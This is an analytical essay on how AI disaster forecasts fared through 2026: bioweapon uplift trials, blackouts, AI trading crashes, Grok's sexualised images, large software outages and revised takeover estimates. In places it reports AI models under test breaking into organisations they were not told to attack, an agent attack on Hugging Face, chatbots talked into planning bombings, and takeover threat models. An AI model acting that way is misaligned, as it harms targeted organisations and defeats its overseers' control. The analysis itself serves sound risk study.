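| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| Same, with safeguards on AI models and screening by suppliers | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who took the experts' answers literally should therefore have raised their risk estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

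A later experiment, however, found no clear evidence that AI helped novices do laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed all the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without.

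After learning the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes a similar conditional estimate for attackers working alone. It puts the annual chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI becomes capable enough.

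AI does not seem to have helped the attacker in any publicly known biological attack. Almost all the forecasters expected this, so it is very weak evidence about who was right. Under the 0.3% estimate, the chance of a year without a major epidemic was 99.7%, and under the 1.5% estimate it was 98.5%. It would take about 91 years without a major epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 3 to 1. The forecasts are also for 2028, so their deadline has not come.

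The experts expected safeguards to remove about two thirds of the risk in the third row of the table, but the evidence on real safeguards is mixed. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases in which Anthropic banned researchers whose work could have helped someone develop a weapon. But Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The bans may have interrupted a weapons project or only vaccine research.

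Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that US government investigators posing as members of the public persuaded four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a deadly bombing and the sabotage of the power grid. Neither plan involved a biological attack, but the result makes it unlikely that chatbots' refusals alone have held attackers back. The models may not have been useful enough. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research, but it treats its newer models as more capable.

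A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would show whether the forecasts overestimated AI's usefulness. The best evidence that safeguards prevented an attack would be a court case in which someone planned one, failed to get help from an AI model and gave up. Open models are another test, because anyone can run them without a company's safeguards, as Axios notes. If they become as useful for bioweapons work as other models and still no attack follows, the safeguards on those other models were probably not the main protection. None of this evidence exists yet, so it is still hard to judge warnings like the one in October from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026).

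### A blackout

In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 9% to 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant US blackout before 2028. No such blackout is known so far, and the deadline is more than a year away. If the risk is constant, a 10% forecast implied a 95% chance of no such blackout by now, and the forecast should since have fallen to about 5%.

Large blackouts can happen without AI or hackers. Metaculus' *Will there be a large-scale power outage* (2025) asks whether an outage on continental Europe's main grid will affect several countries before 2028, whatever the cause. In mid-November 2025, the forecast probability was 42%. Such a blackout would support earlier warnings of an AI disaster only if investigators established that AI contributed to it.

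RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters' final probability was 4%, and the question resolved no. A two-hour outage or losses above $1 million could be enough, and AI-written phishing emails could qualify an attack as AI-enabled. This low threshold makes the "no" more informative than one on a question with a $1 billion loss threshold. However, the question excluded attacks by criminals with no ties to a state, who carried out many of the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

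The largest blackouts that people fear would be far beyond anything hackers have done. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion of damage would require cutting power to around 100 million people for about a week. In 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours:

- $100 billion attack: 100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days
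- Ukraine: 225,000 customers × 0.25 days = about 56,000 customer-days

The first is roughly 12,000 times the second, consistent with GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude. GovAI thinks that the main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and that the states most capable of this have strong reasons to fear retaliation. It considers a $10 billion attack much easier.

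Fear of retaliation does not prevent accidents. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, suggested that a government that had already broken into another country's food or water systems could cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. That seems more plausible after the intrusions of 2026, in which models under test attacked organisations they had not been told to attack.

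It is too early to say whether warnings have prevented a blackout, but utilities' records could help to answer this. If the records show that defenders stopped many AI-assisted break-ins before the power went out, better defences helped to prevent a blackout. If there were hardly any break-ins, attackers were probably unable or unwilling to try.

### A crash caused by AI trading

In October 2023, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Financial Times that without swift intervention it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would trigger a financial crisis within a decade. He feared that many firms would rely on the same model or data. If the model's output led them all to sell at once, prices would fall, and that could trigger more sell orders from the models.

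In Gensler's scenario, the trading software itself causes the fall, unlike in January 2025, when investors sold shares because of news about DeepSeek's rise.

Nobody seems to have traced a market crash to AI trading. The closest event involving AI may have come in May 2023, when US share prices dipped by about 0.3% after a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon appeared, then recovered within minutes. The image probably came from an image generator. Trading programs can make a fall worse, as they did in the "flash crash" of May 2010, long before today's AI models.

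Gensler gave no number, but suppose "nearly unavoidable" means a 90% chance of a crisis by October 2033. If the risk stays constant over time, someone who believed this would have given a 49% chance of no crisis by now. A sceptic who put the chance of a crisis by 2033 at 10% would have given 97%, so the record favours the sceptic by about 2 to 1. That is stronger evidence than the quiet years provide about biological attacks, but Gensler's forecast has almost seven years left. The risk may also be concentrated in the later years, when firms will probably let AI make more of their trading decisions.

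Gensler's warning is unlikely to have prevented a crisis. The SEC's main proposal on AI under Gensler dealt with conflicts of interest, not crashes, and the agency withdrew it in June 2025. Stock exchanges do halt trading when prices fall too far, but they introduced those rules after earlier crashes. To test Gensler's theory, regulators could check trading records for days when several firms' models sold the same shares for the same reason. If such selling caused a growing number of small, brief price falls, that would support the warning even if no crisis followed.

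### A harm that few disaster forecasts named

Forecasters who were watching for epidemics and blackouts mostly missed one of the largest AI harms of 2026. Around the New Year, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The episode may partly explain why the OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked in January.

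The danger was known by 2019, when the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic. Kapoor and Narayanan, who dismissed the fears about elections, named sexual images made without consent as a real danger. But forecasters usually measure disasters by deaths and financial losses, so they might not count three million humiliating images as a disaster.

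The Grok case is also some of the best evidence that precautions work. Other leading companies' image generators blocked most such requests, and none is known to have produced sexual images on a similar scale. X restricted the feature in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and British regulators opened an investigation.

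## Large software failures without AI as a yardstick

Ordinary software has already caused several accidents as large as the ones people forecast for AI. These accidents show how often a single technical fault costs $1 billion or kills 100 people with no known involvement of AI. AI now writes and operates a growing share of the world's software, so even if it makes only as many mistakes as people do, it will cause some of the large accidents that would have happened anyway.

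### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. Its program Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them caused the outage:

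1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. Nobody noticed, because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read that input. The first rules that customers received worked for the same reason.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st place. The software that checks new rules assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs, so it approved them.
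4. CrowdStrike sent out the file without trying it on a small group of customers first.
5. Falcon looked for a 21st value that did not exist, read past the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

A test with a specific value, or a check inside Falcon that the value existed, would have prevented the outage. A gradual release would have kept it small. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it had trusted the checking software and the earlier successful releases.

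Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so many machines that already had the file crashed again before they could download a corrected one. GeekWire describes the fix as starting a machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and deleting the file. Many companies' machines also needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

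### What the outage cost

The most quoted estimate of the losses is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix, which sells outage insurance and monitors the services of thousands of companies, found that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 largest US companies other than Microsoft, including every airline on the list. It used a model to estimate their lost revenue and extra costs. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks down the total by industry, including $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for air travel. The air travel figure seems plausible, since Delta alone put its loss at about $500 million.

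The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies, and customers who lost money because a supplier was down, so the full cost could be much higher. But another modelling firm, Guidewire Cyence, estimated only $1 billion to $3 billion. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) lists that range beside estimates of insured losses, with an easily missed footnote explaining that the range covers all economic losses.

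Insurers covered only a small part of the losses. Guy Carpenter, an insurance broker, estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analysts at CyberCube (2024) estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that cyber policies typically start paying only after an outage has lasted four to 12 hours, and that many cover accidents less fully than attacks. Parametrix estimates that insurance usually covers 10% to 20% of large companies' losses from an outage. Applying that share to the insured estimates gives a total between $1.5 billion ($300 million / 0.2) and $15 billion ($1.5 billion / 0.1). The outage therefore almost certainly cost more than $1 billion, but the total is uncertain by a factor of several.

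### Other failures of similar size

| Event | Accident or attack | Cause | Deaths | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Accident | Old trading code started running again | None | $460 million |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Attack | Malware hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software | None known | $10 billion |
| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | Accidents | Flight software responded to false sensor readings | 189 and 157 | Over $20 billion |
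| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Accident | Faulty update | None known | $5.4 billion for the companies Parametrix studied |
| Jaguar Land Rover, from August 2025 | Attack | Hackers halted car production for about five weeks | None known | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Accident | Hidden Windows defect | None known | $7 billion |
| US flight grounding, November 2026 | Probably an accident | Faulty router | None known | $1.9 billion |

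Knight Capital was an American share-trading firm. A technician failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers, and an old, unused function on that server began sending unwanted orders. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. At the rate the firm was losing money, its losses would have reached $1 billion in just over an hour and a half.

The US and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malware that spread by itself from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. It probably did far more damage abroad than its makers had planned.

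On the 737 MAX, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. The software worked as specified, so the fault was in the design.

The last two accidents in the table happened within two days of each other. Microsoft's email and office services began failing on 12 November 2026, and the outage lasted about 38 hours, 18 of them severe, according to *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026). Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on some of its servers. The defect did no harm until planned maintenance reduced capacity, extra Teams chat traffic moved to the same servers, and North American demand peaked.

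On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost 'Billions of Dollars,' Duffy Says* (2026) reports that a router in Arkansas had flooded the FAA's network with connection attempts after a contractor replaced old cables. FBI agents were still working to rule out an attack. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, put the cost at "billions" while asking for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, so he had a reason to choose a large figure.

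The estimates in the table come from Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports the firm's conclusion that November 2026 was the second-costliest month of the century. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that the Microsoft outage affected about 420 million people. The $7 billion estimate works out at about $17 per person, mostly for lost working time. If the true average were $2, the total would be $840 million. Insurance analysts were much less alarmed. Their estimates of insured losses ranged from under $100 million to $700 million. CyberCube pointed out that most reported effects were inconvenience and lost productivity, and that people had other ways to work.

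### A rough base rate

The Metaculus malfunction questions exclude attacks, so the useful base rate is for accidents. Between January 2017 and 5 December 2026 the table has five that cost $1 billion or killed 100 people, counting the two Boeing crashes separately:

5 accidents / 9.9 years = about 0.5 a year

Five events are too few for a precise rate. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.2 a year. The list also depends on judgment. Southwest Airlines lost over $1 billion in December 2022 when its crew-scheduling software could not cope with a winter storm. Counting that would raise the rate to 0.6. The rate would fall to 0.3 without the two accidents of November 2026, which could be left out because the estimate for one relies on lost working time and the other began with a router. But three of the five events have happened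 since the start of 2024, which is about one a year.

Most outages cost far less than $1 billion. Parametrix monitors over 6,000 technology companies, and about 300 of them report an interruption on a normal working day. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) even includes a power failure in the US Virgin Islands. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 is a borderline case. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* mentions potential insured losses of $581 million, and the full cost, including uninsured losses, may have passed $1 billion.

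Accidents that kill 100 or more people are rarer. Only the two Boeing crashes killed that many, a rate of 0.2 a year, and both involved the same design fault. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada came close. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A software bug had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators did not notice the first failures in time.

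### When AI would cause one

If AI is just as reliable as the people it replaces and does a share *s* of the work behind these accidents, it should cause the same share of them. With a base rate of 0.5 accidents a year and *s* = 0.5, AI would cause 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 accidents a year, or one every four years on average.

AI's share will probably rise, so suppose it grows steadily from 20% today to 80% at the end of 2031, 5.07 years from now. The average share is still one half, and the chance of at least one accident caused by AI is:

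1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5 × 5.07) = 72%

| Large software accidents per year | Chance that AI causes one by the end of 2031 | When the chance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | Late 2031 |
| 0.5 | 72% | Mid-2030 |
| 1.0 | 92% | Early 2029 |

The 20% and 80% are assumptions. AI's share of accidents will lag behind its share of new code because faults can stay hidden for a long time. CrowdStrike's mismatch was five months old when it caused the outage, and Knight Capital had stopped using the faulty function in 2003. AI's share will also rise more slowly in flight software, which must pass years of safety checks.

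### The 80% forecast

The 80% forecast on the smaller Metaculus question now looks less alarming. It implies a hazard rate of 0.26 a year, which ordinary software accidents alone would produce if AI caused just over half of them. But forecasters in November 2025 had less reason to give such a high figure. By the same count, there had then been three accidents in 8.9 years, so AI would have had to cause 78% of them to produce that rate.

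The question's exclusion of human negligence could also rule out many of these accidents. Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that a bug behind November's failure had occurred before. If a judge accepted only half of the accidents that AI caused, the 72% in the example would fall to 47%, and if the judge accepted one in five, it would fall to 22%. An estimate of 80% seems too high for the question as written, unless AI turns out to be less reliable than people or large accidents become more common.

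None of these accidents reached the $100 billion threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, so the comparison rests on its other threshold, 50 deaths. If software accidents that deadly happen once every five years on average and AI accounts for 20% of them, the chance of at least one AI accident of that size by the end of 2031 is 18%, close to what the panel implied. The match is partly luck, because the panel also considered attacks and war, while this estimate covers only accidents.

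The example suggests that a yes on the Metaculus question would be weak evidence that AI is dangerous, though many people will take it as proof. A qualifying accident would have a 72% chance if AI were as reliable as people and a 92% chance if it were twice as error-prone, so a yes would favour the higher error rate by only 1.3 to 1. A no would be more informative, favouring equal reliability by about 3.5 to 1.

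### Disputed blame, prevention and shared models

The calculation assumes that someone can tell which accidents AI caused. Companies would probably dispute AI's role, as Amazon did over its cloud outages. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft had not finished its review and at that point blamed a network upgrade. Its report on the Windows defect came a week later. Nothing contradicts the denial, but outsiders can't check who or what wrote the faulty code.

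An incident database could also mistakenly list the CrowdStrike outage as an AI incident because CrowdStrike's Falcon software contains AI models, although the company says the faulty rules were separate from those models.

AI could also lead to an accident that wouldn't otherwise have happened, without making a mistake itself. If AI finds security flaws faster, companies will have to install fixes faster, and a rushed fix written entirely by people could cause the next large outage. CrowdStrike's outage began with an update, and Microsoft's and the FAA's both followed maintenance. In *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Adam Segal describes people who "move fast and fix things" but still break them by accident.

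AI may also prevent failures, for example by testing cases that human testers forget. Suppose AI does half the work over the next five years and causes half as many accidents as people would on the same work. The expected number of large accidents falls from 2.5 to 1.9, but there is still a 47% chance that AI causes at least one. The public would hear about that accident without knowing that AI had prevented others.

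Past accidents could be a poor guide to future losses if many companies rely on the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an outage costing $10 million. If their failures are independent, about ten companies have an outage each year, costing about $100 million in total. If all 1,000 depend on one AI model and fail together, there is a 1% chance a year of a $10 billion disaster. The average yearly loss is the same, but only in the second case can a single event cost more than $1 billion.

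CrowdStrike's customers had their computers fail together because they received the same file at the same time. Software companies suffered less than most, since they mainly run Linux instead of Windows. AI mistakes rarely coincide like this, but they could if a provider changed a model that thousands of companies' agents were using. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), a survey conducted with the software company Splunk, already names agents as a new point of failure. A provider could reduce the risk by giving each change to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike now does. That would catch a fault that crashes machines immediately, but it could easily miss one like Microsoft's, which appeared only when three conditions were met at once.

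## Whether forecasters changed their estimates

Since 2022 AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected and has been involved in hundreds of reported cyberattacks and dozens of deaths, but no accident has clearly reached a disaster threshold. Forecasters therefore had reasons both to raise and to lower their estimates of the chance of an AI disaster. The best evidence of whether they did either comes from surveys and forecasting websites, which record estimates before the outcome is known.

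### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates over four stages. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a good record of what careful people expected beforehand.

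By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

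Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
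| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models largely explains all four outcomes. If they are counted as one test, they favour the experts by a ratio of only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four probabilities would give a ratio of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent.

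The experts were also much more worried about AI, but these results give little reason to trust their warnings more. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. This isn't very surprising, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

Forecasters seem to have become better at predicting AI progress since then. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was roughly right on four of five tests. On the fifth, a test of hacking ability called Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The next year, models broke into several organisations during hacking tests.

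### The same catastrophe in 2022 and 2026

The tournament and the Institute's 2026 panel both included a question about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The 2022 figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
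| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 experts gave one figure for each date, covering every way AI might develop. The 2026 experts gave separate figures for slow and rapid progress, so their overall estimate should lie between the two, below 12% for 2100 and no higher than 5% for 2050. On these numbers, experts have not become more worried about the century as a whole.

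Experts may have become more worried about the next few years. In 2022 they put the risk at 0.35% over the 8.2 years to the end of 2030, or about 0.04% a year. The 2026 experts put it at 1% over 4.6 years in the rapid scenario, or 0.22% a year, which is five times as high. If the rapid scenario is given more than about a 13% chance, the weighted average of the yearly risk in the two scenarios is higher than the 2022 figure.

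The two groups of experts may not be comparable. Only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022, and the Institute recruited its later panel separately. A difference in who took part could easily explain the change from 12% to 10%.

In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants also estimated how much AI progress would change their minds. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and expected to raise it to 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Experts expected to raise theirs from 2% to 6%, so even their initial estimate was higher than the superforecasters' revised one.

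Arguments from other participants had less effect. One forecaster, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament, later wrote that seeing everyone else's results had hardly mattered and that their own estimate had since risen to somewhere in the 30s.

### Metaculus and Manifold

The probability on Metaculus's larger malfunction question, about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032, rose from 25% to 40% in 2025. Samotsvety recorded the 25% in October 2024, and it was unchanged early in 2025. The 40%, from 17 November 2025, appears in the list beside the question by dschwarz and will_aldred. The deadline was also closer by then, so the implied hazard rate had doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.08 a year.

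No malfunction in those months caused anywhere near 1,000 deaths, so AI progress is a more likely reason for the rise than any incident. Only about 41 people seem to have forecast on the question, so a few worried newcomers could also have raised the forecast by several points. The question with the lower threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion, had about 141 forecasters and stood at 80% both early in 2025 and in November.

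If nothing else had changed, a year without a qualifying event should have lowered the 40% estimate to about 35%. A higher estimate in December 2026 would mean that forecasters had become more worried since November 2025.

Another Metaculus question moved the other way. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity. The forecast was 30% in October 2024, with 384 forecasters, and about 40% early in 2025. By June 2026 it was 25%, with 468 forecasters. They may not have thought AI had become safer, because the forecast would also fall from 40% to 25% if the risk from AI stayed the same and the risk from everything else doubled. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, so some forecasters may have become more afraid of nuclear weapons. Forecasters also disagreed widely, and in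 October 2024 the middle half of their estimates ranged from 10% to 67%.

On Manifold's $1 billion question, traders cut the chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026 from 34% to 25% between July and late October 2025, but their estimate for the end of 2030 stayed the same. They apparently concluded from the lack of an incident so far that any such incident would come later than they had thought, but was no less likely by the end of 2030.

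### Why one event settles so little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Institute tried to find out what would make worried and sceptical people agree. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

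The worried and sceptical forecasters hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

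The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, one of the top cruxes would on average narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points, or about 5%. If other questions were just as good and independent of one another, 13 of them would halve the disagreement.

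A made-up example shows why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1%.

| | Today | If testers find the dangerous abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 29% | 19% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 24.9 | 28.45 | 18.95 |

If testers find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap grows by 3.55 points because the worried person's estimate rises by more points. If they don't, the gap shrinks by 5.95 points. If the two results are equally likely, the gap shrinks by 1.2 points on average. Both people respond sensibly to the evidence in this example, so continued disagreement after an alarming incident is poor evidence that either side has ignored it.

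Much of the disagreement was about events after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%. An incident in 2026 provides little evidence about whether a forecast for 2450 is right.

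Incidents could still matter more to sceptics than further arguments would. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A commenter on the Institute's summary of the project suggested that sceptics can point out that such things have never happened, so the other side needs a theory to explain why the future will be different. One of those things has now happened, in the break-ins of 2026. Nobody seems to have asked the 22 participants whether the break-ins changed their minds.

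### The revisions of November 2026

Several well-known researchers became more worried in November 2026. The most prominent was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In spring 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Fortune (2023) quoted him at the time as giving a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans died.

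Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he warned of a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).

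The two estimates are roughly consistent. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant, and he told Patel that the one-year risk would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The estimates are also a large increase on his 2023 figure, which was a 22% chance of a takeover with no near deadline. He now gave a 50% chance of one within three years, although only if nobody slowed down.

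AI progress seems to account for most of the change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a new finding by METR. He also mentioned security incidents in which "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into both companies' systems, but mainly to argue that companies should stop improving their training methods until they could protect those methods from theft. The break-ins by AI models may have influenced him too, since he told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming.

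If there is no takeover by November 2027, that will favour a forecast of 1% over his 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

The METR finding also persuaded other people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders who changed their minds were largely trusting METR's judgment.

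The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the assessment had led many people to expect superhuman AI sooner (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, had earlier predicted a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Her 10% forecast could still turn out to be reasonable, because research can speed up without being fully automated.

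In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström brings forward his estimate of when an AI takeover might come, mainly because AI companies may be close to building systems that improve themselves. The Hugging Face incident made it easier for him to imagine how a takeover could happen. He describes the one that Christiano fears as a "Hugging Face-incident-on-steroids", in which a group of agents gains control of the company that made it.

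### Yudkowsky and Soares on small disasters

In *Will there be warning shots?*, published in August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had already argued that small disasters would do little to settle disagreements about AI risk. They reasoned that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker AI. People could then treat the disaster as a problem with weak AI. If a terrorist made a biological weapon by tricking a model into helping, for example, AI companies might say the solution was a smarter model that could recognise the trick.

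They also doubted that people would respond well to a clearer warning. Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though some scientists suspected a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. They thought people had met earlier signs of trouble in AI with "a collective shrug", and predicted that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news."

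That last prediction was wrong. The attack on Hugging Face was reported around the world, and OpenAI's intrusions in Australia drew a complaint from the prime minister. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that AI companies respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Anthropic did better after the break-ins. It replayed one of them under different conditions and identified training choices that had probably contributed, but it could not explain the model's behaviour as precisely as engineers can explain why a rocket failed.

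They have always argued from how companies build AI and what a superintelligence could do, rather than from incidents, so none of this has to change their estimate of the danger. An alarming incident could hardly make them more worried, because they were already close to certain that building a superintelligence would be disastrous.

### Critics who fear unreliable AI

Other critics think the greater danger is people trusting AI that doesn't work. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender warned in 2021 that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, and that readers would see meaning in it anyway. They take the same view in their October 2026 article on the Chinese ship, which Slashdot quotes at length. They call superintelligent machines "fictional" and argue that the military's reliance on error-prone chatbots was a more serious story. They also complain that this story did not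 prompt lawmakers to call for regulation, as fears of rogue AI had.

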